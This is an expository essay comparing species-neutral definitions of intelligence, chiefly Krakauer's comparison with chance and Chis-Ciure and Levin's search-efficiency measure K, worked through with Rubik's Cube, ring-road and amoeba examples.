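# Defining intelligence as efficiency relative to chance, compared with other definitions that fit animals and machines

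## Why a definition of intelligence should not depend on the species

Intelligence, in its widest scientific sense, is the capacity to reach goals by choosing actions well. Psychologists have measured it in people for more than a century, zoologists look for it in honeybees and octopuses, and computer scientists try to build it. These fields have no common scale, and a number from one usually means nothing in another. Several researchers have therefore proposed definitions that apply to anything that acts on a problem, whatever its body or ancestry. The mathematical biologist David Krakauer defines intelligence by comparison with chance. He calls a solver intelligent if it reaches solutions much faster than random trial would, and stupid if its rule does worse.

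Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, argued for such a definition in *Complexity & Stupidity*, a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris (2016). He objected that the usual definitions rest on tests that only humans, and by and large only English speakers, can take. An IQ test cannot measure how intelligent an octopus is. Krakauer wants a measure that can, because he sees intelligence as a product of evolution, and a measure that works on only one species cannot be used to trace the origins of intelligence.

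The force of the complaint depends on what an IQ score is. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet gave children thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights, and compared each child's result with the results of other children of the same age. William Stern later turned the comparison into a quotient: the age at which a typical child performs that well, divided by the child's real age, times 100. A ten-year-old who did as well as a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since given up the idea of a mental age, as Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, recount. Modern scoring fits the results of a reference group (for children, their age peers) to a bell curve with its mean at 100. With the standard deviation of 15 that is common in the United States,

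IQ = 100 + 15z,

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a person stands above the group's mean. A score of 130 puts somebody two standard deviations up, ahead of roughly 98 people in 100. How many problems the person solved, or how hard they were, does not appear in the number. It is a rank.

IQ works well for ranking people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two theorists of artificial intelligence, count the standard tests among the most stable in psychology and note that scores predict academic performance. Krakauer, however, told Harris that IQ is "more or less" useless even in people, since it mostly measures working memory, which training can greatly improve. In one series of experiments, people with no special gift learned to recall up to 300 digits, when ten or eleven had looked like the limit. This is the weaker part of his case, because trained feats on a single task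 do not show that untrained differences across many tasks mean nothing. Harris made the related point that people may differ innately even if working memory can be trained. But the argument for a species-neutral definition, one that applies without reference to the body, language or ancestry of what it measures, does not depend on IQ failing in people.

If someone wrote a test for octopuses and scored it like a human IQ test, the average octopus would get 100, as the average person does, but the two scores could not be compared. The problem is worse for programs. Legg and Hutter point out that some machines outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and that the spread keeps changing as technology advances. A program's rank could therefore fall every year even if the program stayed the same. They conclude that machines need an absolute measure.

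Psychologists also infer a general ability from a few test items, and that inference depends on facts about human beings, which a better reference group would not change. Vocabulary is a fair sign of a child's ability, but *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) objects that the designer of a language model largely determines its vocabulary. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, makes the same point about chess in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used some general capacity to learn it. A chess program may have acquired its skill another way, so Chollet concludes that its skill is no evidence of that capacity. The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) bases the objection on measurement theory. Researchers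 fit and validate a human test on a defined human population, and the test may not be valid outside that population.

At the extreme, a machine could consist only of separate routines for the usual kinds of IQ question, one for number sequences, one for patterns of shapes and one for verbal analogies. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, remark that such a machine might earn a respectable IQ and be next to useless at anything else. A rudimentary program for passing IQ tests has been built, and José Hernández-Orallo's survey *AI Evaluation* (2014) includes its scores.

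Some researchers still accept human tests for machines. Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski, who call their approach Psychometric AI, hold that an agent is intelligent exactly when it excels at every established and validated test of intelligence, and they later added tests of artistic creativity and mechanical ability. A long enough list would be harder to pass with specialized tricks, but an octopus would still fail nearly every test on it. Legg and Hutter object that lengthening the list reopens the question of which tests belong on it. They seem right, because choosing the tests requires a criterion from outside the list, and that criterion would be the definition of intelligence.

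Zoologists design tasks to suit the animal, but this creates problems. Rats learn some relationships far more easily by smell than through their other senses, so their results on a task that uses lights may reflect the choice of lights rather than their intelligence. Experimenters also cannot explain a task to an animal. They have to reward the right behaviour with food until the animal learns what to do, and Legg and Hutter note that the result then mixes skill at the task with skill at finding out what the task is. It is also unclear how to confirm that the test worked. Children's tests can be checked against school results, but if animal tests were checked against numbers of offspring, bacteria might rank as the most intelligent life on Earth.

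Human expectations can also change the criterion for intelligence. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* recalls that fast learning counted as a mark of intelligence until researchers found that honeybees learn very fast. There may be good reasons to drop this criterion, but embarrassment that a bee outscored a person is not one of them.

### What a species-neutral definition has to supply

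An IQ test depends on people in four ways. Psychologists choose the problems, answers count as right by human standards, the average person marks the middle of the scale, and scores are compared by rank in the human population. A species-neutral definition has to replace all four. It needs a set of problems that does not presuppose a language or a particular sense organ, and a measure of success that an observer can record from outside. It also needs a zero point, a level of performance that counts as no intelligence and does not change with the population. Finally, it needs a way to compare unlike agents, such as a bacterium and a chess program, on one scale.

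Krakauer uses the example of finding an address to explain what the engineer Claude Shannon meant by information. A driver who turns at random will eventually reach the right door, and a driver with a map will reach it sooner. The difference between the two times measures the information in the map. Comparing a driver's time with the time random turning takes can measure the driver's intelligence in the same way.

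The parts of this scene have names in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with learning from reward, and Legg and Hutter use the same names. The driver is the agent, which here means anything that acts on a problem and can receive a score, such as a person, an animal, a cell or a program. The streets are the environment, which the agent acts on and observes. Each turn of the wheel is an action and each street sign is an observation. The environment also sends the agent a reward, a number that indicates how good its present situation is, say 1 on arrival and 0 everywhere else. Reward replaces instructions, much as food does in the animal laboratory, so the agent needs no language. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. Formally, it is a function π that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives a probability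 for every possible next action. This definition doesn't specify how the agent arrives at those probabilities, so it applies to both a person pressing buttons and a program.

Suppose the address is on a ring road with 20 junctions, directly opposite the driver's starting point. With a map, the driver gets there in 10 moves from junction to junction. A driver without a map could take a random walk, a search that picks each move at random from those allowed, with no memory or sense of direction. This driver tosses a coin at every junction to decide whether to go left or right. On a ring of n junctions, a random walk takes k(n − k) moves on average to reach a point k junctions away, which here is 10 × 10 = 100. This average is the chance baseline, the result of acting at random on the same problem, and it serves as the zero point of the score. The driver with the map is ten times as fast as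 chance. A driver who makes a U-turn at every junction does worse than chance, because they go back and forth between two junctions and never arrive.

The calculation doesn't refer to humans, so an ant on a ring of 20 twigs would be scored in the same way. But the score depends on the problem as well as the agent. On a ring with 200 junctions, the driver with the map needs 100 moves and the random walk needs 10,000 on average, so the same driver with the same habits is now a hundred times as fast as chance.

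Success can be something other than reaching a place, such as winning money. In Legg and Hutter's "Two Coins Game", a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and wins a dollar for a right guess. With fair coins, the best guess is one head, which is right half the time and earns an average of 50 cents a round. A player who picks 0, 1 or 2 at random is right a third of the time, so the chance baseline is about 33 cents. Always guessing two heads earns 25 cents.

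### From informal definitions to formal ones

People wanted a definition that covers more than humans before these formal tools existed. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some 70 informal definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from researchers in artificial intelligence. A few are circular, such as Edwin Boring's 1923 remark that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Others resemble later formal definitions. In 1991, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum described intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in a search space that looks immense beforehand, which is very close to Krakauer's idea. Herbert Woodrow's phrase, "the capacity to acquire capacity", anticipates Chollet's definition.

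Legg and Hutter found three features that the definitions have in common. Intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The sentence does not mention learning or understanding because, in their view, an agent without them would not succeed in a wide range of environments.

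Legg and Hutter's definition names no species, which makes it useful here. But it omits Lenat and Feigenbaum's "quickly" and Ray Kurzweil's requirement that the agent make the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter do consider speed elsewhere. In *Universal Intelligence* they observe that an agent with unlimited time might solve a hard problem by trying a vast number of possible solutions, and that this would not take much intelligence. A natural next question is how much faster an agent is than blind trial.

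In biology, the cognition theorist Pamela Lyon of the University of Adelaide objected to calling what simple organisms do "minimal" or "proto" cognition, because these terms imply that only animals with elaborate brains have full cognition. In *Of what is "minimal cognition" the half-baked version?*, Lyon (2020) proposed a "phyletically neutral" definition, meaning one that favours no branch of the tree of life. She defines cognition as the sensory and other information-processing mechanisms by which an organism gets to know features of its environment, values them and deals with them productively, so as to meet its "existential needs", the most basic being survival, growth and reproduction. She compares cognition with respiration, which both whales and single cells must carry out to stay alive.

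Lyon and Cheng (2023) explain in *Basal cognition* that every living thing has cognition by this standard. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* senses the chemicals around it, compares their present state with their state a moment earlier, and steers by the difference, which requires a short-term memory. Lyon and Cheng concede that biologists have not agreed on which forms of life are cognitive and may not adopt such a broad conception.

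Whatever its merits in biology, the definition has two limits as a way to measure intelligence. It classes both the bacterium and the whale as having cognition, but does not quantify how much each has. It also ties cognition to an organism's need to stay alive, so although it is neutral between species, it does not obviously apply to machines such as chess programs, which have no such need.

The definitions compared below aim at the wider kind of neutrality, and each offers a quantity or the beginnings of one. Krakauer asks whether a solver does better or worse than random trial, using a Rubik's Cube as his example. Search efficiency, written K, turns his comparison into a number for organisms and other searchers by counting the powers of ten that separate a random walk's expected use of resources from the agent's. Optimization power measures how improbable it is, in bits, that a random draw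 would give an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence, written Υ (capital upsilon), as the reward an agent would earn on average over all computable environments, with the simpler ones weighted more heavily. Chollet asks how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its experience and its priors, meaning the knowledge it had before it met the task. He states that he wants to measure human-like intelligence, so his definition again uses people as a point of reference, this time deliberately.

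## Krakauer's definition: solving a Rubik's Cube at random, by a bad rule and by a good one

Krakauer has used a Rubik's Cube to explain his definition in two published conversations. In the earlier one, Nautilus' *Ingenious* (2015), he compared three ways of handling a scrambled cube. Someone who turns the faces at random will solve it, but only after many lifetimes. Krakauer calls this ignorance, because the person doesn't know what to do. Someone who turns the same face over and over will never solve it, and he calls this stupidity. He defines intelligence as a set of rules that guarantees a solution within a certain number of steps.

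A year later he gave Harris the same example and made the comparison with chance explicit. The person with the rules does "significantly better than chance", the person who keeps to one face does "significantly worse than chance", and random turning is the zero point between them. Krakauer thinks this matches everyday speech, in which people call a mathematician smart for making an equation look easy and call it stupid to try to solve it by repeatedly dividing by two.

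### The cube in numbers

The standard cube has 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 positions, or about 4.3 × 10¹⁹. A player can turn each of its six faces by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so there are 18 possible turns at every position.

Qu, Rokicki and Yang (2024), in *Rubik's Cube Scrambling Requires at Least 26 Random Moves*, treat random turning as a random walk among the cube's positions. In the long run the walk visits every position equally often, so the average number of turns between two visits to the solved position equals the number of positions, 4.3 × 10¹⁹. A walk that starts from a scrambled cube takes about as long to reach the solved position, because the starting position soon stops mattering. Qu, Rokicki and Yang showed with a supercomputer that thoroughly scrambling a solved cube takes at least 26 random turns, and simulations in *How not to scramble a Rubik's cube* (2025) suggest that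 46 are enough. At one turn a second, 4.3 × 10¹⁹ turns take about 1.4 × 10¹² years, or about a hundred times the age of the universe.

A person who turns only one face of the cube sees four positions, because four quarter-turns bring the face back to where it began. For any given face, this method can solve the cube from only three scrambled positions, and from any other it never will, however long the person continues.

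At the other extreme, Rokicki, Kociemba, Davidson and colleagues (2010) proved in *God's Number is 20* that no position needs more than 20 turns. The calculation took about 35 years of computer time, which Google donated. Methods that people can memorise usually take more than 40 turns, but even a 40-turn solution is about 10¹⁸ times as fast as the random walk. *The Evolution of Stupidity (and Octopus Intelligence)*, a Forking Paths essay on Krakauer's ideas, puts the human advantage over random trial at trillions of times. But Max Park solved a cube in 3.13 seconds in 2023, which is about ten million trillion times as fast as making one random turn a second.

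### Ignorance, error, stupidity and genius

Krakauer distinguished five conditions when he spoke to Nautilus. Ignorance is having too little data for any amount of cleverness to help. Being wrong is reaching a false answer when more data would make a right one more likely. Stupidity, which he said is not simply the opposite of intelligence, is following a rule under which more data does not help and may even make a wrong answer more likely. Intelligence is finding simple solutions to complex problems, and genius is making the problems go away.

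Krakauer's description of ignorance fits a driver without a map better than it fits someone solving the cube. Shannon measured information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one position of the cube takes log₂(4.3 × 10¹⁹), or about 65 bits. Someone who looks at all the cube's faces has all of those bits but may still not know what to turn. They lack a method, and they would not get one from more data about the position. Krakauer's "data" therefore has to include instructions as well as observations.

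Krakauer took his examples of stupidity from the history of science. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli saw markings on Mars and called them canals, which Krakauer attributes to ignorance. Percival Lowell then explained them as the irrigation works of an alien civilisation and, in Krakauer's telling, defended this by saying that the more he looked, the more canals he saw. This fits Krakauer's definition of stupidity because more observation made Lowell surer of a false theory.

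The other example is less convincing. In 1912 Alfred Wegener suggested that the continents had once fitted together, and his colleagues objected that nothing could have moved them. Krakauer allows that their objection may have been an error at first, but he calls it stupidity that geologists still rejected the idea after Arthur Holmes proposed a mechanism in the 1930s. Yet geologists changed their minds in the 1960s, after surveys of the sea floor. Since more data eventually helped, Krakauer's own distinction would make them wrong and very slow to correct themselves, rather than stupid.

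Krakauer's example of genius is Johannes Kepler. Earlier astronomers had added circles upon circles to their models as new observations came in, and Kepler replaced them all with the ellipse. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipse by a law of gravity, and Albert Einstein later replaced Newton's theory. In Krakauer's view, genius simplifies everything but looks slightly mad at first, because it changes the terms in which people describe the problem. He offers no way to measure this. Comparison with chance would not help, because a chance baseline requires a fixed set of possible moves and Kepler changed the set.

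### Two tests of stupidity

Krakauer gave different tests for a stupid rule in two interviews. He told Nautilus that a rule is stupid if more data does not improve the chance of a right answer. He told Harris that a rule is stupid if it takes longer than chance to solve the problem, or never solves it. A person who keeps turning one face of the cube while somebody reads out the instructions fails both tests. Forking Paths merges the tests by treating slower-than-chance performance as the extreme case of a rule that data cannot improve. But a rule can fail either test while passing the other.

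A driver on the ring road with 20 junctions always goes clockwise and ignores every street sign. No data will improve this driver's route, so the rule is stupid by the data test. But it is fairly intelligent by the speed test, because the driver reaches an address k junctions ahead in k moves, while the random walk takes k(20 − k) on average. The driver beats chance for every address except the one just behind the starting point, where both average 19 moves.

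In the Two Coins Game, a player might see both coins come up heads in the first three rounds and decide to guess two heads from then on. If the coins are fair, the player is then doing worse than chance. A few dozen more rounds should be enough for the player to correct the mistake, so by the data test the player is only wrong.

The speed test also needs a chance baseline, and it is hard to say what that would be for theories about Mars. Krakauer told Harris that Europe's use of Roman numerals for some 1,500 years was "unbelievably stupid", because they are so bad for multiplication and division and a better system existed in India and Arabia. This example does have a baseline, but Roman numerals pass the test, because a clerk using them would have found a product far sooner than by guessing. Here Krakauer is comparing a method with the best one available, which is a third standard and much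 harder to meet.

The speed test is more practical for a measure that has to work on any species, because an observer can apply it by counting moves. The data test requires an experiment that gives the agent more information and an opportunity to use it. However, the speed test doesn't distinguish a fixed habit from a correctable mistake.

### Whether reversing a wrong answer helps

There is an objection to placing stupidity below zero. Someone who answers every true-or-false question wrongly seems to know a great deal, since anyone who reverses the answers will get them all right. Shannon's mathematics supports this. If true and false are equally common and a person answers either kind correctly with probability p, each answer carries

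1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about the truth. The result is zero at p = 0.5. It is 0.53 bits at p = 0.9, and also 0.53 bits at p = 0.1.

The objection is right that reliably wrong answers contain information, but this does not make whoever gives them intelligent. Krakauer's speed test applies to a policy, and a policy that produces wrong answers fails even if an outsider could extract information from them. Reversing the answers is a different policy, and to adopt it somebody must first discover that the answers are reliably wrong, which takes feedback and some sense.

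Reversal also works well only when there are two options. The essay *reversed stupidity is not intelligence* points out that there are a million ways to get something wrong, so negating a bad argument does not produce a good one. With four equally likely options, learning that one is wrong gives only log₂(4/3), or 0.42, bits of information. With 18 options, it gives 0.08 bits. On the ring road, reversing the driver who makes a U-turn at every junction gives a driver who never turns back and so arrives. On the cube, a person who stops turning one face still has 15 other turns to choose from and no hint about which is right. Even an expert who deliberately turned the cube further from its solution every time would be a poor guide, because turning the same face the opposite way would usually lead further away too.

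However, a listener can learn something about other arguments from a bad one. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* describes a claim that people tend to make for bad reasons. A listener who knows this can give less weight to the next person who makes the claim, but has no reason to think it less probable than before anybody made it. Similarly, when animals score below chance on a test, the score may be evidence of a consistent habit but not of any knowledge of the right answer.

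### Expertise as the probability of a forward step

Krakauer later returned to the cube with the computer scientists Gülce Kardeş and Joshua Grochow. Krakauer, Kardeş and Grochow (2025), in *Universality in Collective Intelligence on the Rubik's Cube*, describe expertise with a single number. They reduce each position to its distance from the solution, meaning the smallest number of turns that would solve it. A turn takes the solver one step closer with probability p_f, the forward probability, and one step further away with probability 1 − p_f. The average gain per turn is the difference between these probabilities, 2p_f − 1, so a solver who starts G steps away needs about

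G/(2p_f − 1)

turns. With G = 20, a perfect solver (p_f = 1) needs 20 turns. At p_f = 0.75 the average gain is half a step per turn and the solve takes 40 turns. At p_f = 0.6 it takes 100. By this formula, the usual memorised methods, with their forty-odd turns, correspond to a p_f of slightly less than 0.75.

The number summarises a whole solve and does not literally describe each turn, because human solvers use memorised sequences that often break up a finished part of the cube and restore it a few turns later.

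A random turn of the cube usually leads away from the solution, so p_f = 0.5 is better than chance. When the cube is one turn from solved, for example, only one of the 18 possible turns solves it. Two others turn the right face by the wrong amount and leave the distance unchanged, and the other 15 lead further away. Solving the cube by random turning takes 4.3 × 10¹⁹ turns on average. If the cube were a line of 20 steps and a coin toss decided the direction of each turn, solving it from the far end would take 400 turns on average, or less than seven minutes at one turn a second.

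The same pattern holds farther from the solved state. Counts by Rokicki and colleagues show that, over most of the range, each distance has about 13 times as many positions as the one before. Random turns are also roughly 13 times as likely to lead outward as inward. Odds of 13 to 1 against the solver at each of 17 steps multiply to about 10¹⁹, which is why solving the cube at random takes so long. Outward turns stop being more likely only at a distance of 17 or 18, where Qu and colleagues find over 93% of all positions and where inward and outward turns roughly balance.

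Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge this outward bias, but they do not conclude from it that a solver with a forward probability (p_f) below 0.5 need not be stupid in Krakauer's sense. On a line with a limit of 20 steps, a solver with p_f = 0.45 takes about 2,500 turns to reach the solution from the far end. More than half of its steps go the wrong way, but it is still about 10¹⁶ times as fast as random turning on the real cube. The forward probability can rank experts, but a value of 0.5 does not correspond to chance.

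### Twenty years of competition records

To see how expertise had grown, Krakauer and colleagues took record-breaking solves from the World Cube Association, which referees competitions, and averaged the times for each year. The records covered five sizes of cube, from 3 × 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 × 7, over as many as 19 years, and three sizes solved blindfolded, over 17 years. For the standard 3 × 3 × 3 cube, the yearly average has fallen and appears to be levelling off between 3 and 4 seconds.

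They then assumed that the community's forward probability rises along an S-shaped curve, as learning often does:

p_f(T) = ½ + 1/(2(1 + e^(r(τ − T)))).

Here T is the year of competition, r is the learning rate and τ is the year in which p_f rises fastest, at which point it equals 0.75. Putting this into the formula for the expected length gives

P(T) = G(1 + e^(r(τ − T))).

Long before τ, the exponential term dominates, and solving times fall by nearly the same percentage every year. Later they level off. The researchers set G to 1 for every cube, so only τ can reflect any extra difficulty of the larger cubes.

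An exponential decline fitted the sighted records clearly better than a straight line or a power law. When the researchers divided each cube's times by its first record, the five curves coincided, with the same learning rate of 0.1 a year. Only τ differed, and it came later for the larger cubes. Blindfolded solvers improved faster for the first eight years, at a rate of 0.3 a year, then slowed to 0.1. Krakauer and his co-authors attribute the fast phase to the spread of memory palaces, in which solvers turn the cube's pieces into images and place them along an imagined route.

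One of their headline figures, that solving times halve every ten years on average, does not match the fit. At the fitted rate of 0.1 a year, times halve in ln 2/0.1, or 6.9 years. Halving in ten years would need a rate of about 0.07. They may have confused halving with falling by a factor of e, to 37% of the starting value, which does take ten years. The levelling-off at the end would lengthen the halving time, but then it would not be constant, as the paper says it is.

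The fit for the number of turns raises a bigger problem. The paper gives a rate of 1/5 a year, twice the rate for time. In 2005 the best competitors needed about as many turns as the best proven limit, 28 or 29. At 1/5 a year, 28 turns would fall to fewer than four in a decade. But competitors began to reach 20 around 2015, and fewer than one position in 400 can be solved in fewer than 16 turns. The rate therefore makes sense only as the speed at which competitors approached a minimum number of turns.

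The records show steady proportional improvement in solving times across cubes of very different sizes. They are weaker evidence about p_f, because nobody observed it turn by turn. The researchers interpret r as skill in carrying out sequences and τ as the time the community needs to collect enough sequences, but record times also fall when more people compete or when manufacturers make smoother cubes. The assumed curve also starts at one half, far above the value for random turning.

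### Making hard problems easy

Krakauer describes what intelligence does as "making hard problems easy", and his group has tried to show how this happens. Kardeş, Krakauer and Grochow (2025), in *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact*, studied the Soma Cube, a puzzle of seven pieces that form a cube. They began with a trial-and-error search and measured its branching factor, the number of options open at each step. Then they added strategies one at a time: grouping pieces into larger chunks beforehand, trying the more promising options first, choosing which part of the puzzle to settle first, and ruling out dead ends by inference. Small savings at each step multiply, so if a search has seven steps and a strategy cuts the options at each from ten to five, the number of possible sequences drops from 10,000,000 to 78,125.

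In his more recent work, Krakauer's idea of ease also includes flexibility and using few resources. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, reserve the word intelligence for a general capacity to learn and solve problems quickly, with few concepts and little energy, using methods that adapt readily to new problems. They therefore call a calculator capable but not intelligent, although its rules guarantee an answer and easily beat chance. This definition is narrower than the one Krakauer gave Harris, under which a good set of rules for the cube was enough. It also makes it doubtful that a competitive cuber's speed shows intelligence, since much of it comes from memorised rules.

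Krakauer's definition is unusually broad in that it includes physical skill. He told Nautilus that gifted athletes are intelligent in the same sense as mathematicians, since they make something very difficult look effortless. He thinks people call mathematicians intelligent, potters talented and athletes skilled mainly to protect the standing of their own field. He suspects that people refuse to count movement as intelligence partly because no human can match the ease with which dolphins swim and birds fly. He adds that if efficiency includes the energy neurons use, the brain's motor system is arguably more intelligent than its frontal cortex.

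This conclusion follows from a comparison with chance, because muscles that contracted at random would almost never get a ball over a net. But a heart also pumps blood far better than randomly contracting muscle would. Anyone who calls the athlete intelligent on this ground alone has to explain why the heart isn't intelligent too. The most likely answer seems to be flexibility, since a tennis player adjusts to each new ball and can learn another stroke.

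### The dispute over IQ and working memory

Krakauer's low opinion of IQ comes partly from this emphasis on performance. If intelligence is how far a solver outdoes chance, anyone who learns a method for the cube becomes more intelligent at solving it. He told Harris it was "rubbish" to say that a person who has learned a great deal merely looks smart.

Researchers on general intelligence, unlike Krakauer, measure what people's performances on different mental tests have in common. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations *g*. Krakauer disputed that *g* is independent of what people have learned. He cited the digit-recall experiments, which he took to show that training extends working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

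Those experiments do not show that training raises *g*. As Krakauer said, the participants had learned clever ways of encoding digits. The cube study by Krakauer and colleagues describes a similar technique, in which people recall long lists of numbers by linking them to places they have already memorised. Such techniques do not necessarily help with reasoning problems. To show a gain in *g*, experimenters would have to train people on one task and find improvement on unrelated tests. Trials of working-memory training have mostly found gains on tasks similar to the practised one and little improvement on other tasks.

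Krakauer does believe that learning some skills improves others. He told Harris that people who master the abacus also get better at language and geometric reasoning. That would be the right kind of evidence, but he did not describe the studies behind it. He also accepted Harris's point about innate differences. He said the size of those differences "is actually not known", though he thought studies of deliberate practice had made them look smaller than people used to assume.

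## Measuring how much faster than a random walk an organism reaches its goal

Krakauer compares solvers with chance in words, so his definition has no unit. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (2025), Robert Chis-Ciure, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, and Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, put much the same comparison into a formula. They define intelligence as search efficiency, K, and measure it in powers of ten. By their calculation, an amoeba crawling up a chemical gradient scores about 2, and a flatworm regrowing its head in poisoned water scores about 21.

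Chis-Ciure and Levin deliberately chose cases such as the amoeba, which has no neurons, and the flatworm, which loses its brain along with its head. In an earlier essay, *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett (2020) urged biologists to treat cells and tissues as agents with agendas, even if unthinking ones. Levin thinks a body contains many problem solvers, from molecular networks to organs. People notice intelligence mainly in medium-sized things that move through ordinary space, but a cell can also move through possible patterns of gene activity, and a tissue through possible shapes.

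Critics argue that words such as "memory" and "decision" come from research on animals with brains and become metaphors when biologists apply them to cells. Chis-Ciure and Levin want a measure that does not depend on these words. They compare organisms with a random walk because it is not based on any species, whereas scoring an amoeba against a person would treat humans as the standard. They expect the objection that every organism obviously beats blind search, and answer that a calculation shows by how much and produces a number that could turn out to be wrong.

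### The problem space

In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, described human problem solving as a search through a space of possible states. Chis-Ciure and Levin expand this description to five elements:

P = ⟨S, O, C, E, H⟩.

S is the set of states, including the starting states and the goal states. O is the set of operators, the moves that turn one state into another. Each move takes time or energy, which can be measured in seconds, joules or molecules of ATP, which cells use for energy. C is the set of constraints, the moves that are physically impossible in a given state. E is the evaluation of how good each state is for the organism. H is the horizon, the number of steps the organism looks ahead.

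On a Rubik's Cube, S contains the 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions and O contains the 18 turns. C excludes twisting a single corner piece in place, because the mechanism prevents it. E might be the number of turns still needed to solve the cube, and H the number of turns the player plans ahead.

Newell and Simon mostly treated evaluation and constraints as part of the solver's strategy. Chis-Ciure and Levin make them part of the problem space because they believe organisms can change them, an ability they regard as typical of biological intelligence. This ability is awkward for K, which compares two searches through the same space. If an organism changes which moves are possible, K has to be defined on either the old space or the new one. Krakauer's idea of genius has the same difficulty in the case of Kepler.

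### How K works

The cost of a search is the sum of the costs of its moves. Let τ_blind be the average cost of reaching the goal by a random walk among the permitted moves, and τ_agent the average cost under the organism's own policy. Search efficiency is

K = log₁₀(τ_blind/τ_agent).

The driver with the map needed 10 moves on the ring road and the random walk needed 100, so K = 1. A 40-turn solution of the Rubik's Cube has a K of about 18. Each extra unit of K means the search takes a tenth as many steps relative to chance. Since log₂ 10 is about 3.32, one unit of K equals 3.32 bits, where each bit means half as many steps relative to chance.

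At K = 0 the agent does as well as chance. Below zero it does worse than the random walk, which is stupidity by Krakauer's speed test. If a player keeps turning one face of a cube that can't be solved that way, K is minus infinity. Strictly, K is also minus infinity for any agent with even a small chance of never reaching its goal, because a single attempt that never ends makes the average infinite. A practical version of K would need a time limit or a rule for counting failures, and Chis-Ciure and Levin provide neither.

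When two agents face the same problem, the difference between their scores is log₁₀(τ₂/τ₁), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the resources each agent uses. The random walk cancels out, so it doesn't affect which agent scores higher. It does set the zero point of the scale, and it matters when comparing scores on different problems.

K is weakest at comparing performance on different problems. Chis-Ciure and Levin claim that it corrects automatically for the difficulty of the task, because both the random walk and the organism take longer in a larger space. But the two times need not grow at the same rate. On the ring road, the same driver's K rises from 1 to 2 when there are 200 junctions instead of 20. If the flatworm's 21 were comparable with scores on the cube, the worm would beat a perfect cube solver, who scores about 18. Chis-Ciure and Levin insist that K is relative to a defined problem space,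 but they also want to put amoebas, flatworms and the vertebrate cortex on one axis.

They also show that K can add up over the stages of a problem. This holds when the ratio for the whole problem is the product of the ratios for its stages, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Take a lock with two dials of ten digits each that opens only when both are right. Random trial takes 100 attempts on average. Somebody who has narrowed each dial to two digits and guesses among those needs 4. The ratio is 5 for each dial, which gives a K of 0.7, and 25 for the whole lock, which gives a K of 1.4.

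On most journeys, the moves needed for consecutive stages add rather than multiply. If the driver has to cross two ring roads in succession, the random walk takes 200 moves and the driver with the map takes 20, so K is still 1. K is additive only where a blind searcher has to get several things right at once, as with the lock. Researchers would have to show that a biological process has this structure before splitting its K among its parts.

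### An amoeba following a chemical signal

*Dictyostelium discoideum* is a soil amoeba about 10 µm long, or a hundredth of a millimetre. It crawls towards higher concentrations of a chemical called cyclic AMP. Chis-Ciure and Levin imagine a cell that has to travel 100 µm, ten times its own length, to reach a patch of food. Without a gradient to follow, the cell would wander about like a drifting particle. Biologists describe such wandering by a motility coefficient, D, which is larger for cells that spread out faster. With D between 30 and 40 µm² a minute, the random walk over a distance L of 100 µm takes about

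τ_blind = L²/D = 250 to 333 minutes,

or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. Chis-Ciure and Levin put the cell's own time at 100 seconds. The cell is then 150 to 200 times as fast as chance, and K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

Cyclic AMP does not lead the cell to food. Starving cells release it, and *Cell Shape Dynamics* describes how it guides them towards the centres where they gather. This mistake doesn't affect the arithmetic, but the travel time does. Covering 100 µm in 100 seconds takes a speed of 60 µm a minute, which is several times too fast. In the same paper's description of the problem space, the cell pushes out a foot of about 3 µm every 15 seconds. Even if every push moved the whole cell forward by the full 3 µm, the cell would travel only 12 µm a minute. *Cell Shape Dynamics* gives the amoeba about the same speed as a neutrophil, a white blood cell that hunts bacteria, and neutrophils usually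 crawl at 10 to 20 µm a minute.

At 12 µm a minute the journey takes 500 seconds instead of 100. The cell is then 30 to 40 times as fast as a random walk, and K is about 1.5. At 20 µm a minute K would be about 1.8.

The motility figure comes from *Hypoxia triggers collective aerotactic migration in Dictyostelium discoideum* (Cochet-Escartin, Demircigil and colleagues, 2021), which reports a coefficient of 19.2 µm² a minute in ordinary air and 40.2 at 0.4% oxygen, about a fiftieth of the normal level. The range of 30 to 40 therefore describes cells that are short of oxygen. In ordinary air the random walk would be slower, so K would be about 0.3 higher.

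Cochet-Escartin and colleagues also found that amoebas short of oxygen drifted towards it at 1.1 µm a minute. At that speed they cover 100 µm in an hour and a half, while a random walk with D = 40.2 takes just over four hours, so K is only about 0.4. The same species can be about thirty times as fast as chance when following one chemical and less than three times as fast when following another.

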